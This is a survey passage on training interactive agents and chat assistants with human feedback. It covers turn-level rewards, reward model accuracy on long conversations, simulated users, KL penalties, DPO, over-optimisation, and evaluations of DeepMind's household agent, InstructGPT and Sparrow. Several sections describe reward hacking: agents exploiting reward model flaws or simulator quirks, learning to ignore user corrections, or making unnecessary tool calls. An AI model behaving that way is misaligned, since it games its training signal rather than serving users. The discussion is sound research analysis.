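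Alternatively, the reward model can score each reply given the conversation up to that point. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses the mean of these scores as the reward for the conversation. Suppose an assistant can answer a vague request immediately and score 0.8, but then scores only 0.5 on each of the next two turns because it misunderstood the user. If it asks a question first, it scores 0.4, then 0.8 and 0.9. An assistant that maximizes only the score of its next reply will answer immediately, while one trained on the mean will ask, because asking gives a mean of 0.7 and answering immediately gives 0.6. The method still relies on the reward model to score the later replies correctly, and the paper found that the assistant continued to exploit the reward model's flaws.

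Giving each turn its own credit is difficult. A common training method generates several replies to the same message and compares their scores, but after the first turn the conversations differ, so the second replies answer different messages. *MICA* (2026), which deals with emotional support conversations, notes that generating alternatives at every turn would solve this but make the number of conversations grow exponentially. Four alternative replies at each of five turns would produce 1,024 conversations. *MICA* instead combines each reply's immediate score with a measure of how the rest of the conversation went.

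What a turn-level score measures also matters. Lambert describes process reward models, which score every step of a written chain of reasoning. People or programs label the training steps as correct, neutral or incorrect, but a correct step doesn't necessarily lead towards the solution. Similarly, an assistant's reply can be accurate throughout but address the wrong problem. DeepMind's marks partly avoid this problem because raters judged whether the solver had made progress.

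Raters also have to agree on how good a turn is. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how language models respond to people in crisis, had clinicians label the same conversations in two ways. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.64 when they judged the final reply against written criteria, but only about 0.03 when they labelled individual turns. The researchers therefore dropped their attempt to measure how replies got worse over a conversation. The written criteria may explain much of the difference, so the result doesn't show that people can never judge single turns reliably. But a reward model trained on labels with so little agreement would learn mostly noise.

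Turn-level labels were more useful in the illustrated conversations that Chen and colleagues studied, where annotators scored specific qualities. They also trained models on early turns and tested them on later ones. Accuracy improved as the training data covered more turns, but it improved less for turns further ahead. A developer therefore can't rely on judgements of short conversations to train a reward model for long ones.

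### How well reward models judge long interactions

Most available training data contains little information about whole conversations. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *MUSIC* that widely used datasets consist mostly of single exchanges or of conversations that differ only in the last reply. A reward model can learn from such pairs which final reply is better, but the pairs include no examples where one assistant follows the user's wishes throughout and another gradually loses track of them.

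Collecting human judgements on pairs of long conversations is expensive, so Li and colleagues generated the pairs automatically. They took the opening of a conversation and had the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro continue it twice, playing both the user and the assistant for up to five turns. In the better version, the assistant answered the user. In the worse version, the model changed each user message into a related but different request, then wrote a good answer to that request. The altered request didn't appear in the finished conversation, so the assistant seemed fluent but kept answering the wrong request.

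The researchers added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. They trained a second model on the ordinary pairs alone. To compare the two, they ran new three-turn conversations in which an assistant wrote two, four or eight candidate replies at each turn and one of the reward models picked a reply. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the finished conversations and preferred those guided by the model trained on the extra pairs. The advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test mainly of single exchanges, also rose from 85.7% to 87.2%, largely because of better results on reasoning questions.

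These results suggest that the extra pairs help, but the test was narrow. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the synthetic conversations, simulated the user in the test and judged the outcome, so the reward model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences. No people judged the conversations. The worse conversations all showed the same kind of failure, answering a slightly different question, while real assistants fail in many other ways, such as breaking a limit the user set earlier.

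Both reward models trained for 2,500 steps of 64 pairs, so training also repeated the smaller dataset more, with about 2.2 passes compared with about 1.5 for the larger one. Since repetition can cause overfitting, some of the advantage may have come from having more data of any kind.

Later tests found that evaluators made substantial errors on longer and more complicated interactions. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of complete recordings of agents using software tools. Evaluators had to pick the better recording in each pair, so guessing would score 50%. A general language model acting as a judge did best, at 69.96%, and the best reward model that produces a single score reached 69.21%. The correct answers were based on initial ratings from a panel of three language models, and people checked a sample of 291 pairs. The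 evaluators included 2025 models such as GPT-5, so the newest models may do better.

The evaluators' accuracy was fairly steady for inputs under 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Above 32,000 tokens it dropped sharply, and several evaluators did worse than chance. Most recordings were much shorter, so the figures for the longest inputs are probably based on few examples.

The kinds of evaluator error matter more for interactive agents. When a user changed a request partway through, weak evaluators often gave the higher rating to the agent that completed the original plan. They also tended to favour agents that made unnecessary tool calls over those that answered directly. They often failed to penalise a safety violation that followed a long run of helpful turns. An agent trained on such scores could learn to ignore corrections and make unnecessary tool calls.

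Long conversations without tools are also hard to judge. *PRMB* (2026) tests reward models on counselling dialogues that continue over several sessions. One model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, picked the better of two replies 84% of the time but the best of a larger group only 61% of the time. The larger number of replies could explain the drop by itself, since a model with an independent 84% chance of getting each of three comparisons right would get all three right about 59% of the time. Still, choosing among many candidates is closer to what happens in training, so accuracy on pairs alone gives too favourable an impression.

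Using a general language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues found that such judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on individual turns and much less on whole conversations. Training on long inputs may help more than using a larger model. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that even the best reward models that write out their judgements were unreliable when the history was long. On long inputs, a model with 8 billion parameters that had been trained for them outperformed models with around 70 billion and matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also remained strong on short inputs.

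## Training the agent when the other party is a person

A reward model can score as much behaviour as training requires, but an interactive agent also needs someone to give it instructions and answer its questions. Each update to DeepMind's household agent used 96 stretches of practice of 50 time steps each, and training takes many thousands of updates. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that most reinforcement learning algorithms are too unstable and need too much experience to train easily with live people. Developers therefore usually replace the person with a recording or a model during training.

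### The training objective

Developers usually want the agent to earn a high reward without moving too far from the policy it started with. The standard objective combines the two aims:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π‖π₀)

Here x is the situation, such as the conversation so far, y is the agent's reply or action, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π is the policy being trained, and π₀ is the starting policy, which usually comes from imitation learning. E is an average over situations and the agent's choices in them, so the first term is the agent's average reward.

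The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the policy has moved:

KL(π‖π₀) = E[ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]

The KL divergence between the trained policy and the original policy is zero if the two are identical. If training makes a reply ten times as probable, that reply contributes ln 10, or about 2.3, whenever the agent gives it. The constant β sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. Without a penalty, the agent could drift into behaviour that raters have never judged, where the reward model is least reliable.

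This objective has an exact solution, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use in their experiments:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose an assistant initially gives a curt answer 80% of the time and a helpful one 20%, with rewards of 0 and 1. If β is 1, the best policy gives the helpful answer 40% of the time. If β is 0.25, it does so 93% of the time, and the divergence rises from 0.11 to 1.27. A reply with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, which is another reason to train by imitation first.

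The penalty also works for whole conversations. The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of the agent's messages and the other party's messages. The other party's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* proves that the divergence for the whole conversation is the expected sum of the divergences at the agent's own turns. The penalty therefore applies only to the agent's choices, but it accumulates, so a divergence of 0.5 per turn comes to 5 over ten turns.

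### Replaying or imitating the setter

DeepMind mainly used a method it calls setter replay. The program picks a recorded episode, puts the rooms and objects back where they were, and repeats the human setter's words and movements step by step while the agent acts freely. The agent gets varied, real instructions without anyone having to be present.

The drawback of a recording is that it can't respond to the agent. If the setter asked for "the ball" and the agent asks which one, the agent gets no answer unless the original solver asked the same thing at the same moment. The reward model may score such questions highly, but the agent can't practise using the answers. The recorded setter may also move on to a new request before the agent has finished the old one. And the agent can only practise on requests already recorded.

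The team therefore also used imitation learning to train a model of the setter on recordings of people giving instructions and asking questions. This model had the same architecture as the solver and stayed fixed while the solver learned. A learned setter can react to what the solver does, but its instructions have to make sense, be possible in the current room, and vary enough for the solver to learn from them.

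Agents trained with the two methods did equally well when people gave them live instructions. On 162 scenarios from episodes in which people had tried to challenge the agent, the agents trained with learned setters did significantly worse than the others. The two groups did equally well on an older set of scenarios with easier instructions.

The last test supports the team's suspicion that the hardest scenarios explained the difference. Imitation may be part of the cause, since a model that copies typical setters will mostly produce typical requests. The team called the experiment a first step, and the comparison doesn't show whether training with learned setters improved the solver's dialogue, which was the main reason for using them.

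### Language models as simulated users

Chat developers can get a user simulator much more easily, by prompting a language model to play the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how closely such simulators resemble people. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, always with the same customer service agent.

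The simulators were easier for the agent to serve than people were. Of the messages from GPT-4o, one of the simulators, 1% were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages. Simulators tended to give all the details at the start, while a person might say only that they needed help with a return. When something went wrong, simulators often politely tried another approach, while people complained. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, and separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

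The people in this study were acting out written roles, so real customers may differ from simulators even more than they did. Simulators are also hard to make realistic, even when their faults are known. When the researchers wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their findings, some of its behavior became more like people's, but its overall score on a sample of 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

These are problems for testing, and they matter for training only if they change what the agent learns. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this by training copies of one small assistant with different simulators and keeping everything else the same. Three simulators were role-playing language models. The first had only instructions and a goal, the second began with a real user's opening message, and the third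 also had a personality, such as being impatient. The fourth was a language model fine-tuned on the users' side of real conversations with ChatGPT.

The table shows the trained assistants' scores, which language model judges gave on a scale from 0 to 100. The new simulator was fine-tuned on later conversations that did not appear in any assistant's training. The last column uses 1,024 tasks from real users, and the assistant that met more items on a task's checklist won that task.

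| Simulator used in training | Score with that simulator | Score with the new simulator | Win rate over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play from instructions | 88.5 | 73.0 | 55.4% |
| Role-play with a real opening message | 86.8 | 74.7 | 59.9% |
| Role-play with a personality | 83.8 | 76.8 | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 82.5 | 82.8 | 68.4% |

Some simulators are easier to score well with than others, so the scores in the second column aren't strictly comparable. Still, all the assistants trained with role-players did worse with the new simulator, while the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator did not. Using a bigger language model for the role-players didn't help significantly. But when Suh and colleagues increased the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters, the resulting assistant's win rate rose to 75%.

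They also had 283 people write short texts with two assistants at once and pick the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the simplest role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so the training made no detectable difference to people. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%. This is good evidence that the choice of simulator matters, at least for small assistants and writing tasks. The checklist results suggest that it matters less for mathematics and coding, where the assistants showed no significant difference.

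Simulators fine-tuned on real conversations aren't always more realistic than general models. The four specialised simulators that Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested were all less like people than the best general models, and one sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent. The researchers attributed this to difficulty following complex role instructions. A simulator can apparently write like a real user in open conversation and still fail to act as a customer with a particular order and complaint.

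*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluating assistants. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because a simulator used to compare finished assistants mainly has to rank them correctly. During training, the assistant keeps adjusting to whatever the simulator responds to, including its quirks.

Simulators are probably safer when the agent asks narrow questions. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) built an agent that helps non-experts specify a website by having them choose or rank options. Users can also answer that they don't know or don't care. The simulated user works from a full description of the target website, so the researchers can check how many of the requirements reach the final document. A simulator that only picks options has fewer ways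 to be unrealistic than one that writes whole messages, although its preferences may still be clearer than a real customer's.

### Simulators that also supply the reward

In most of this work, a separate language model judges the conversation and supplies the reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the user simulator as the judge. Before writing each message, the simulator writes a short private assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5. The assistant's reward is the average rating over the conversation.

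The private rating is useful because users rarely say what they think of a reply. A user who gets a poor answer may just rephrase the question. When the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro label users' reactions in real conversations, it found criticism in 14% of turns and praise in only 1%.

In 909 conversations about mathematics and document writing, the trained simulators' ratings had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 with those of real people, depending on the simulator's size. The correlation for prompted models of the same sizes was 0.24 to 0.34. Even the trained simulators' ratings were only a rough guide to what people thought.

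A small assistant met 28.8% of checklist requirements before reinforcement learning and 41.4% after training on the user simulator's own ratings. Other combinations of simulator and judge reached between 39.8% and 41.1%, so the quality gain over them was slight. The clearer benefit was that training without a separate judge took less than half the computation. A language model scored the final results, and no people used the assistants. If the same model simulates the user and rates the assistant, any misunderstanding it has of users can affect the conversation and the score in the same way.

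### Practising on stored conversations

Developers can avoid simulation by training on recorded conversations. DeepMind considered collecting a vast number of interactions between people and agents and learning from them offline, without further interaction. But the recordings show only what happened after the old agent's actions. If the new agent would have asked a question instead, nobody knows how the person would have answered.

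Chat developers can get around this by training on single replies, with stored conversations as the context. The user's earlier messages are real, but the assistant never has to continue the conversation after its own reply.

As a compromise, Suh and colleagues suggest starting training from a real conversation and having the simulator continue it for only a few turns, so that it has less time to drift from realistic behaviour. They also suggest retraining the simulator periodically, because users may react differently as the assistant changes, and a simulator fitted to conversations with an old assistant can't reflect that.

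### Combining imitation with reinforcement learning

DeepMind continued to train its household agent by imitation during reinforcement learning. Some computers supplied recordings of people, while others ran the agent in the simulated house with replayed setters. Each training batch contained equal numbers of sequences from the two sources. The agent also continued to train on the image-and-language matching task used to train the reward model.

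For reinforcement learning, the team added an output that estimates how much reward is still to come. Training makes an action more probable if it turns out better than this estimate and less probable if it turns out worse. Movement and speech shared rewards and estimates, but their losses had different weights. The imitation loss counted five times as much for language as for movement, while the reinforcement learning loss counted a fifth as much. Speech therefore stayed much closer to what people in the recordings had said.

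The team also tried the KL penalty and found in practice that only the part of the policy that decides when to speak needed it, with a weight of just 0.001. The paper doesn't explain why.

One possible explanation is that continued imitation already kept the agent's movements and choice of words close to human behaviour, but did little to stop it talking too much. The agent decides whether to speak at every time step, and should nearly always stay silent. If the probability of speaking rose from 0.1% to 1% per step, the agent would make ten times as many remarks, but its predictions for the silent steps would hardly get worse. A direct penalty for departing from the original timing would discourage this increase. The team didn't test this explanation.

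### Optimising the whole conversation

When people compare whole conversations, the training algorithm has to work out which replies made one better than the other. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* does this by estimating a Q-value for each possible reply. The Q-value is the probability that the finished conversation will be preferred if the agent gives that reply and then follows its current policy, minus the expected future KL penalties. Training raises the probability of replies with high Q-values.

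The paper also replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two finished conversations and predicts which one people would prefer. This model can represent preferences that no single score can. For example, judges might prefer a lively lesson to a thorough one, a thorough lesson to a short one, and a short lesson to a lively one. The Bradley-Terry model can't fit this cycle, because each lesson would need a higher score than the next.

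With no scores to maximise, the researchers look for a policy that does at least as well as any other in head-to-head comparisons, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The agent plays against itself by holding two conversations on the same topic. The preference model compares them, and the agent moves towards whatever did better while staying close to its starting policy. The researchers proved that an idealised version of this procedure converges to the equilibrium, but the simplified version for neural networks has no such guarantee.

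The method was tested on simulated lessons, in which a teacher model tried to suit a student who might prefer discussion to lectures. The comparison included ordinary single-turn RLHF and a multi-turn version that scored only the finished conversation. Google's Gemini Ultra judged the results. Multi-turn RLHF beat single-turn RLHF 55% of the time with 770-million-parameter models and 82% of the time with 3-billion-parameter models. The best self-play method beat multi-turn RLHF 71% and 86% of the time, respectively.

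The researchers also tried a stronger single-turn method, which continued the conversation from both candidate replies before judging them. It still did worse than the multi-turn methods. They suggest that these judgments went out of date because training kept changing the policy, and with it how the conversations would continue.

In a second test, a model sold cars, and the sale price was the known reward. Self-play on preferences averaged 58.6, about the same as training on the price itself (58.4), while multi-turn RLHF averaged 53.2. Preferences between whole conversations can evidently carry enough information to train on. But language models played every human part in both tests, and Gemini Ultra also supplied the preferences for the lessons, so the results don't show that people would have learned more from the better teacher.

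Later methods still considered the whole conversation but estimated the effect of a reply differently. *Regressing the Relative Future* continues conversations from a reply to see how they turn out, then fits the change in the policy's probabilities to the difference in outcome between replies. Suh and colleagues had two language models score each finished conversation from 0 to 10. These models were given the user's goal, which the assistant had to infer from the messages, so their scores could reflect whether it had solved the right problem. Naous and colleagues instead averaged ratings of the individual turns. Both groups compared several attempts at the same task, which removes the need for a separate estimate of future reward.

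### Direct preference optimisation

Developers can also train the policy on comparisons without fitting a reward model first. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, follows from the exact solution to the training objective. Solving that equation for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x

Any policy can therefore be read as a reward model, in which a reply's reward depends on how much more probable it has become since training began. In a comparison between two replies to the same message, the last term is the same for both and cancels. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the policy and its starting point:

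loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)))

Suppose both replies started with a probability of 0.2, and training has moved the chosen one to 0.3 and the rejected one to 0.1. The ratio of new to old probability is 1.5 for the chosen reply and 0.5 for the rejected one. If β is 1, the policy implies that a rater would pick the chosen reply 75% of the time. If β is 0.1, the same change implies only 53%, so training will push the probabilities further apart to match raters who nearly always agree.

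Training the agent only on stored comparisons is simpler than reinforcement learning because the developer doesn't need a simulated user. In the method's basic form, however, the agent never tries new behaviour during training, so it can't discover a good reply that is missing from the data.

The exact solution also assumes that the agent controls everything in y, but in a conversation the user writes part of it. A policy can't make a helpful answer from the user more probable just because it would raise the reward. DPO can still train individual replies given the conversation so far, but comparing whole conversations requires a method that accounts for the user's turns, as the Q-values above do.

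### Over-optimisation

An agent that trains for long enough will start to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The score it gets from the reward model then keeps rising while its behaviour stops improving or gets worse.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. This is expected for small changes, because doubling a small change in the policy roughly doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the divergence. However, the score can keep rising after people stop seeing any improvement.

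Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the gap between the score and real quality. This takes more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so a large reward model played the human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised against a smaller model and watched the large model's score, which they called the gold score. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they fitted two curves:

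- Best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest reward: gold score = d(a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-n curve returns to the starting quality at twice the peak's distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to it at about 2.7 times the peak's distance, or 7.4 times the peak's divergence. The decline after the peak can therefore be slow, and a developer who looks only at the reward may not notice it for some time.

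Larger reward models and more data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Larger policies did not over-optimise more than smaller ones. The KL penalty made training settle earlier, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was no better than without the penalty. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

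A KL penalty can still help limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared it with a method that rewards varied behaviour and makes no reference to the starting policy. The KL penalty pulls the policy back more strongly the further it moves, while the alternative does not pull it back at all. The paper also found that the same divergence two models tolerated without immediate collapse coincided with severe over-optimisation in a third model of intermediate size. A limit that is safe for one model may therefore be wrong for another.

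DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for reply length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

Aouad and colleagues have since worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of data. They assume that the quality of replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. If K is the largest divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of replies that are relevant to a given request, the average gain can't exceed:

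s × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If K is smaller, the policy can't move far enough to use the information in the comparisons. If the data term is smaller, moving further brings no more real improvement, however high the reward goes. Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the data limit slowly. Increasing pM from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises it only from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations.

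Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. The best achievable quality closely followed the predicted square root of the logarithm, even when noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the results rule out faster growth more firmly than they establish the exact formula. The researchers selected or reweighted finished replies instead of training a policy, and they left tests with human preferences to future work.

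All these measurements concern single replies or answers at the end of a prompt. An agent that practises with a simulator can also exploit the simulator's habits, as the role-play results suggest, and limiting the divergence does not make the simulated user more realistic. The household agent's reward rose throughout training, and by a similar amount on episodes held back from training, so it had not simply memorised the recorded instructions. But the same reward model scored both sets of episodes, and the setters in both were recordings. The team therefore had to test the agent with people to find out whether it had become better at dealing with them.

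## How much interaction improves

To test whether training has made an agent better at interacting with people, evaluators need measures that don't rely on its reward model. The usual measures all have weaknesses, which affect how much weight the results deserve.

### Ways of measuring improvement

The most direct test is to have people use the agent and say whether it did what they wanted. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people used the agent for five minutes at a time, gave it about 3.5 instructions per episode, and recorded whether each interaction succeeded. These live tests include the vague wording and changes of mind that agents meet in practice. But they are slow, and they can understate the difference between two agents, because people tend to give weaker agents easier instructions.

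DeepMind therefore also tested the agents on its 162 replayed scenarios. Each agent continued every scenario ten times, and people judged the resulting 1,620 recordings per agent as successes or failures. Every agent faced the same requests, which were harder than usual because the setters had been trying to challenge the agent. Replays are a poor test of dialogue because nobody in them can answer the agent's questions.

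Once someone has written a scripted task, it can run without people. A program gives the agent an instruction, such as to put one named object next to another, and then checks the objects' positions. DeepMind's six tasks covered going to a place, lifting, positioning, naming colours, counting and saying whether an object exists. The checks are brittle, as the trouble with "light blue" showed, and an agent's score doesn't necessarily match how people judge the agent in natural interaction.

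Developers of chat assistants mostly report win rates, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's reply to another's. A win rate only compares two models, so an assistant can win 85% of the time and still give bad answers. The figure also means little unless the reader knows which other model was used.

Finally, researchers can measure the outcome of a task, such as whether a program passes its tests or how long a person took to finish a document. Outcomes are harder to dispute than opinions, but many requests have no checkable outcome, and a frustrating conversation can still produce a correct result. Companies can also compare versions of a product on their customers, but nearly all the people in the studies below were paid participants.

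### The household agent

After training on human judgements, DeepMind's agent succeeded in 89% of live interactions. The paper gives this as 93% of the human success rate in one place and 92% in another, which implies that people succeeded about 96% of the time. The agent therefore failed nearly three times as often as people did, in 11% of interactions compared with about 4%.

The agent did significantly better than one trained by imitation alone. In DeepMind's 2021 tests, the imitation agent had succeeded in about 75% of live interactions. Live scores from different rounds of testing aren't strictly comparable, but if that figure is roughly right, feedback closed more than half the gap between the imitation agent and people.

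The agent also finished tasks sooner. The team timed each task from the setter's instruction until the setter judged it complete. The agent's advantage was clearest when it had to move around or handle objects. Discounting later rewards probably contributed.

The team tested whether enlarging an imitation agent could improve it as much as feedback, with less effort. An agent trained on feedback, with 71 million parameters, did better than an imitation agent with 165 million, both on the scripted tasks and in the replayed scenarios. Feedback also helped at each of the other sizes the team tried, from 5 million parameters upwards, and performance kept rising with size. The team enlarged the reward model along with the agent, so these results don't show which of the two needed the extra capacity.

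The positioning task shows most clearly what reinforcement learning added. A program scored the task by checking where the objects ended up, so raters had no influence on the result. The imitation agent stopped improving after about 700,000 training updates. When the team added reinforcement learning from that point, the success rate roughly doubled.

The team also trained agents with the scripted tasks' own checks as the reward. These agents did well on the scripted tasks but poorly in the replayed scenarios, where the instructions came from people. The team presumes that they couldn't cope with the variety of human requests. This supports the case for learning from human judgements, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The scripted rewards covered six narrow tasks in artificial language, while the reward model had learned from millions of marks on all sorts of requests. Scripts for several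 hundred tasks might have produced a better agent, though writing them would have been laborious.

Training helped less with answering questions than with carrying out instructions. The team doesn't explain why, but part of the reason may be that its training settings gave the agent less freedom to change what it said than how it moved. The recorded setters also couldn't respond to anything the agent said.

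The two rounds of tower-building brought the agent above the human score, but on a narrower test. Raters judged replayed tower scenarios, and the human score came from ordinary participants rather than expert builders. The setters varied their requests, asking for towers of particular objects or in particular places, so the agent couldn't succeed by learning one fixed routine.

Both rounds started from the same imitation-trained agent, so the second agent was not trained on top of the first. It had more than twice as much data, and some of that data recorded a better agent's behavior. The tower experiment can't separate the effects of these two advantages, but Bai and colleagues did so for their chat assistant. They trained one version on about 44,000 comparisons of an early model's replies and another on the same number drawn equally from three stages of the project, including replies from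 models already trained on feedback. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second version, so fresh data helps even when the amount of data stays the same.

### When feedback makes an agent worse

DeepMind compared finished agents after very large amounts of feedback. But when someone corrects an agent only a few times, any particular update may make it worse. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this problem in *Assessing Policy Updates*, with 280 people and a small grid game. The agent had to reach a goal while collecting valuable coloured balls and avoiding lava. Participants watched it play and, whenever they disagreed with a move, entered the one they would have made. The program then proposed whichever of its ready-made policies agreed best with their corrections so far. Each participant did this five times.

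This experiment shows how reliably a few corrections point towards better behaviour, although it wasn't RLHF because nobody trained a policy on them. The game had a known scoring rule, so the researchers could compare the policies' scores. In the group whose agent switched policies automatically, the new policy scored higher than the old one in 74% of cases on the board the participant had just corrected, but in only 65% when scores were averaged over 18 boards.

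Participants often failed to notice harmful updates. Some of them saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected, then chose which to keep. When the update had made the agent worse overall, they chose correctly only 42% of the time, which is below chance, even though they had been told that updates could make the agent worse. Another group saw the two policies on the board where their scores differed most and chose correctly 73% of the time.

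Their final agents also scored higher, averaging 9.77, compared with 8.11 for those that switched automatically. But the program needed the scoring rule to find the most revealing board, and RLHF is mainly for situations where no such rule exists. A developer can at least test an updated agent outside the situations where people gave feedback.

### Following the user's intent in chat

The results for chat assistants start with three projects from 2022. Their systems were far less capable than current assistants, but the projects measured the effect of training on feedback by comparing versions of a model with and without it.

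OpenAI's InstructGPT started from GPT-3, a language model that was good at continuing text but often didn't do what the user asked. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to some prompts and to rank four to nine of the model's answers to each of the others. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate the written answers, then used RLHF to train it on the rankings.

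The contractors preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT was better at keeping to explicit limits, such as a two-paragraph maximum, and less likely to attempt the wrong task.

Not all of that gain came from human rankings. GPT-3 improved a good deal when its prompt included a few examples of instructions being followed, and InstructGPT won 71% of the time against this version. It won about 73% of the time against a model trained only to imitate the contractors' written answers, which is a better measure of what the rankings and reinforcement learning added. The imitation-trained model did better than the prompted GPT-3 in the team's other comparisons, so InstructGPT should have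 beaten it less often. The margins of error overlap, and small differences between win rates from separate tests don't mean much.

InstructGPT's training rewarded single answers to single prompts, and only about 8% of the customer prompts were chat, so its results are better evidence about following instructions than about holding a conversation. Bai and colleagues tested conversation directly by having crowdworkers chat with two models at once and pick the better reply at each turn. The workers preferred the models trained on feedback to the starting model, and liked the regularly retrained version best.

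Bai and colleagues at Anthropic also paid professional writers to compose conversations in which an assistant gave helpful, honest answers. Crowdworkers preferred the model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. The researchers warn against reading much into this, because nobody was trying to make the model fail and the conversations may not resemble real work.

DeepMind's Sparrow could search the web, so a simple win rate might have reflected raters' habit of choosing replies with quotations, or replies without them. Glaese and colleagues therefore had raters choose among three replies, one from the model under test and one each from two untrained versions, one that always searched and one that never did. The best system combined reinforcement learning with a final selection step, in which it wrote eight replies, four of them based on search results, and the reward models picked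 one. Raters chose this system's replies most often, and people who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in only 8% of conversations.

### Getting the facts right

Training can make answers more pleasant without making them more accurate. The 2022 systems became more accurate, but by less than you might expect from their win rates.

InstructGPT invented information in 21% of tasks such as summarising a given text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than its GPT-3 counterpart. When told to answer "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to do so, while GPT-3 was more likely to state something false with confidence. InstructGPT still sometimes made up facts, accepted false premises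 in questions, and gave long, hedged answers to simple questions.

Raters found Sparrow's answer both plausible and supported by the quoted passage in 78% of the cases where it gave evidence, but most of the improvement over the untrained model disappears without the selection step:

| Version | Plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Untrained, decides for itself when to search | 70% |
| Untrained, best of eight replies | 71% |
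| Reinforcement learning, best of two replies | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of eight replies | 78% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points. When the untrained model decided for itself, it gave evidence on fewer of the turns that needed it and may have skipped the harder ones, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. Even so, reinforcement learning seems to have helped here mainly by giving the selection step better replies to choose from.

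An answer can also match its source and still be wrong if the source is wrong. To check for this, some members of the Sparrow team fact-checked 100 ordinary conversations with Sparrow and 100 with an untrained version that couldn't search. They judged 63% of Sparrow's factual replies to be true, compared with 44% for the other version, and about 80% of Sparrow's to be at least mostly true. The gain is large, but it combines the effects of training and access to a search engine. The team also says it isn't difficult to find questions that Sparrow gets wrong.

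### What stayed the same or got worse

Ouyang and colleagues found that training GPT-3 on feedback lowered its scores on two reading comprehension tests, on HellaSwag (a test of everyday reasoning), and on French-to-English translation. They largely reversed these losses by mixing in more of GPT-3's original training, without making the contractors like the answers any less.

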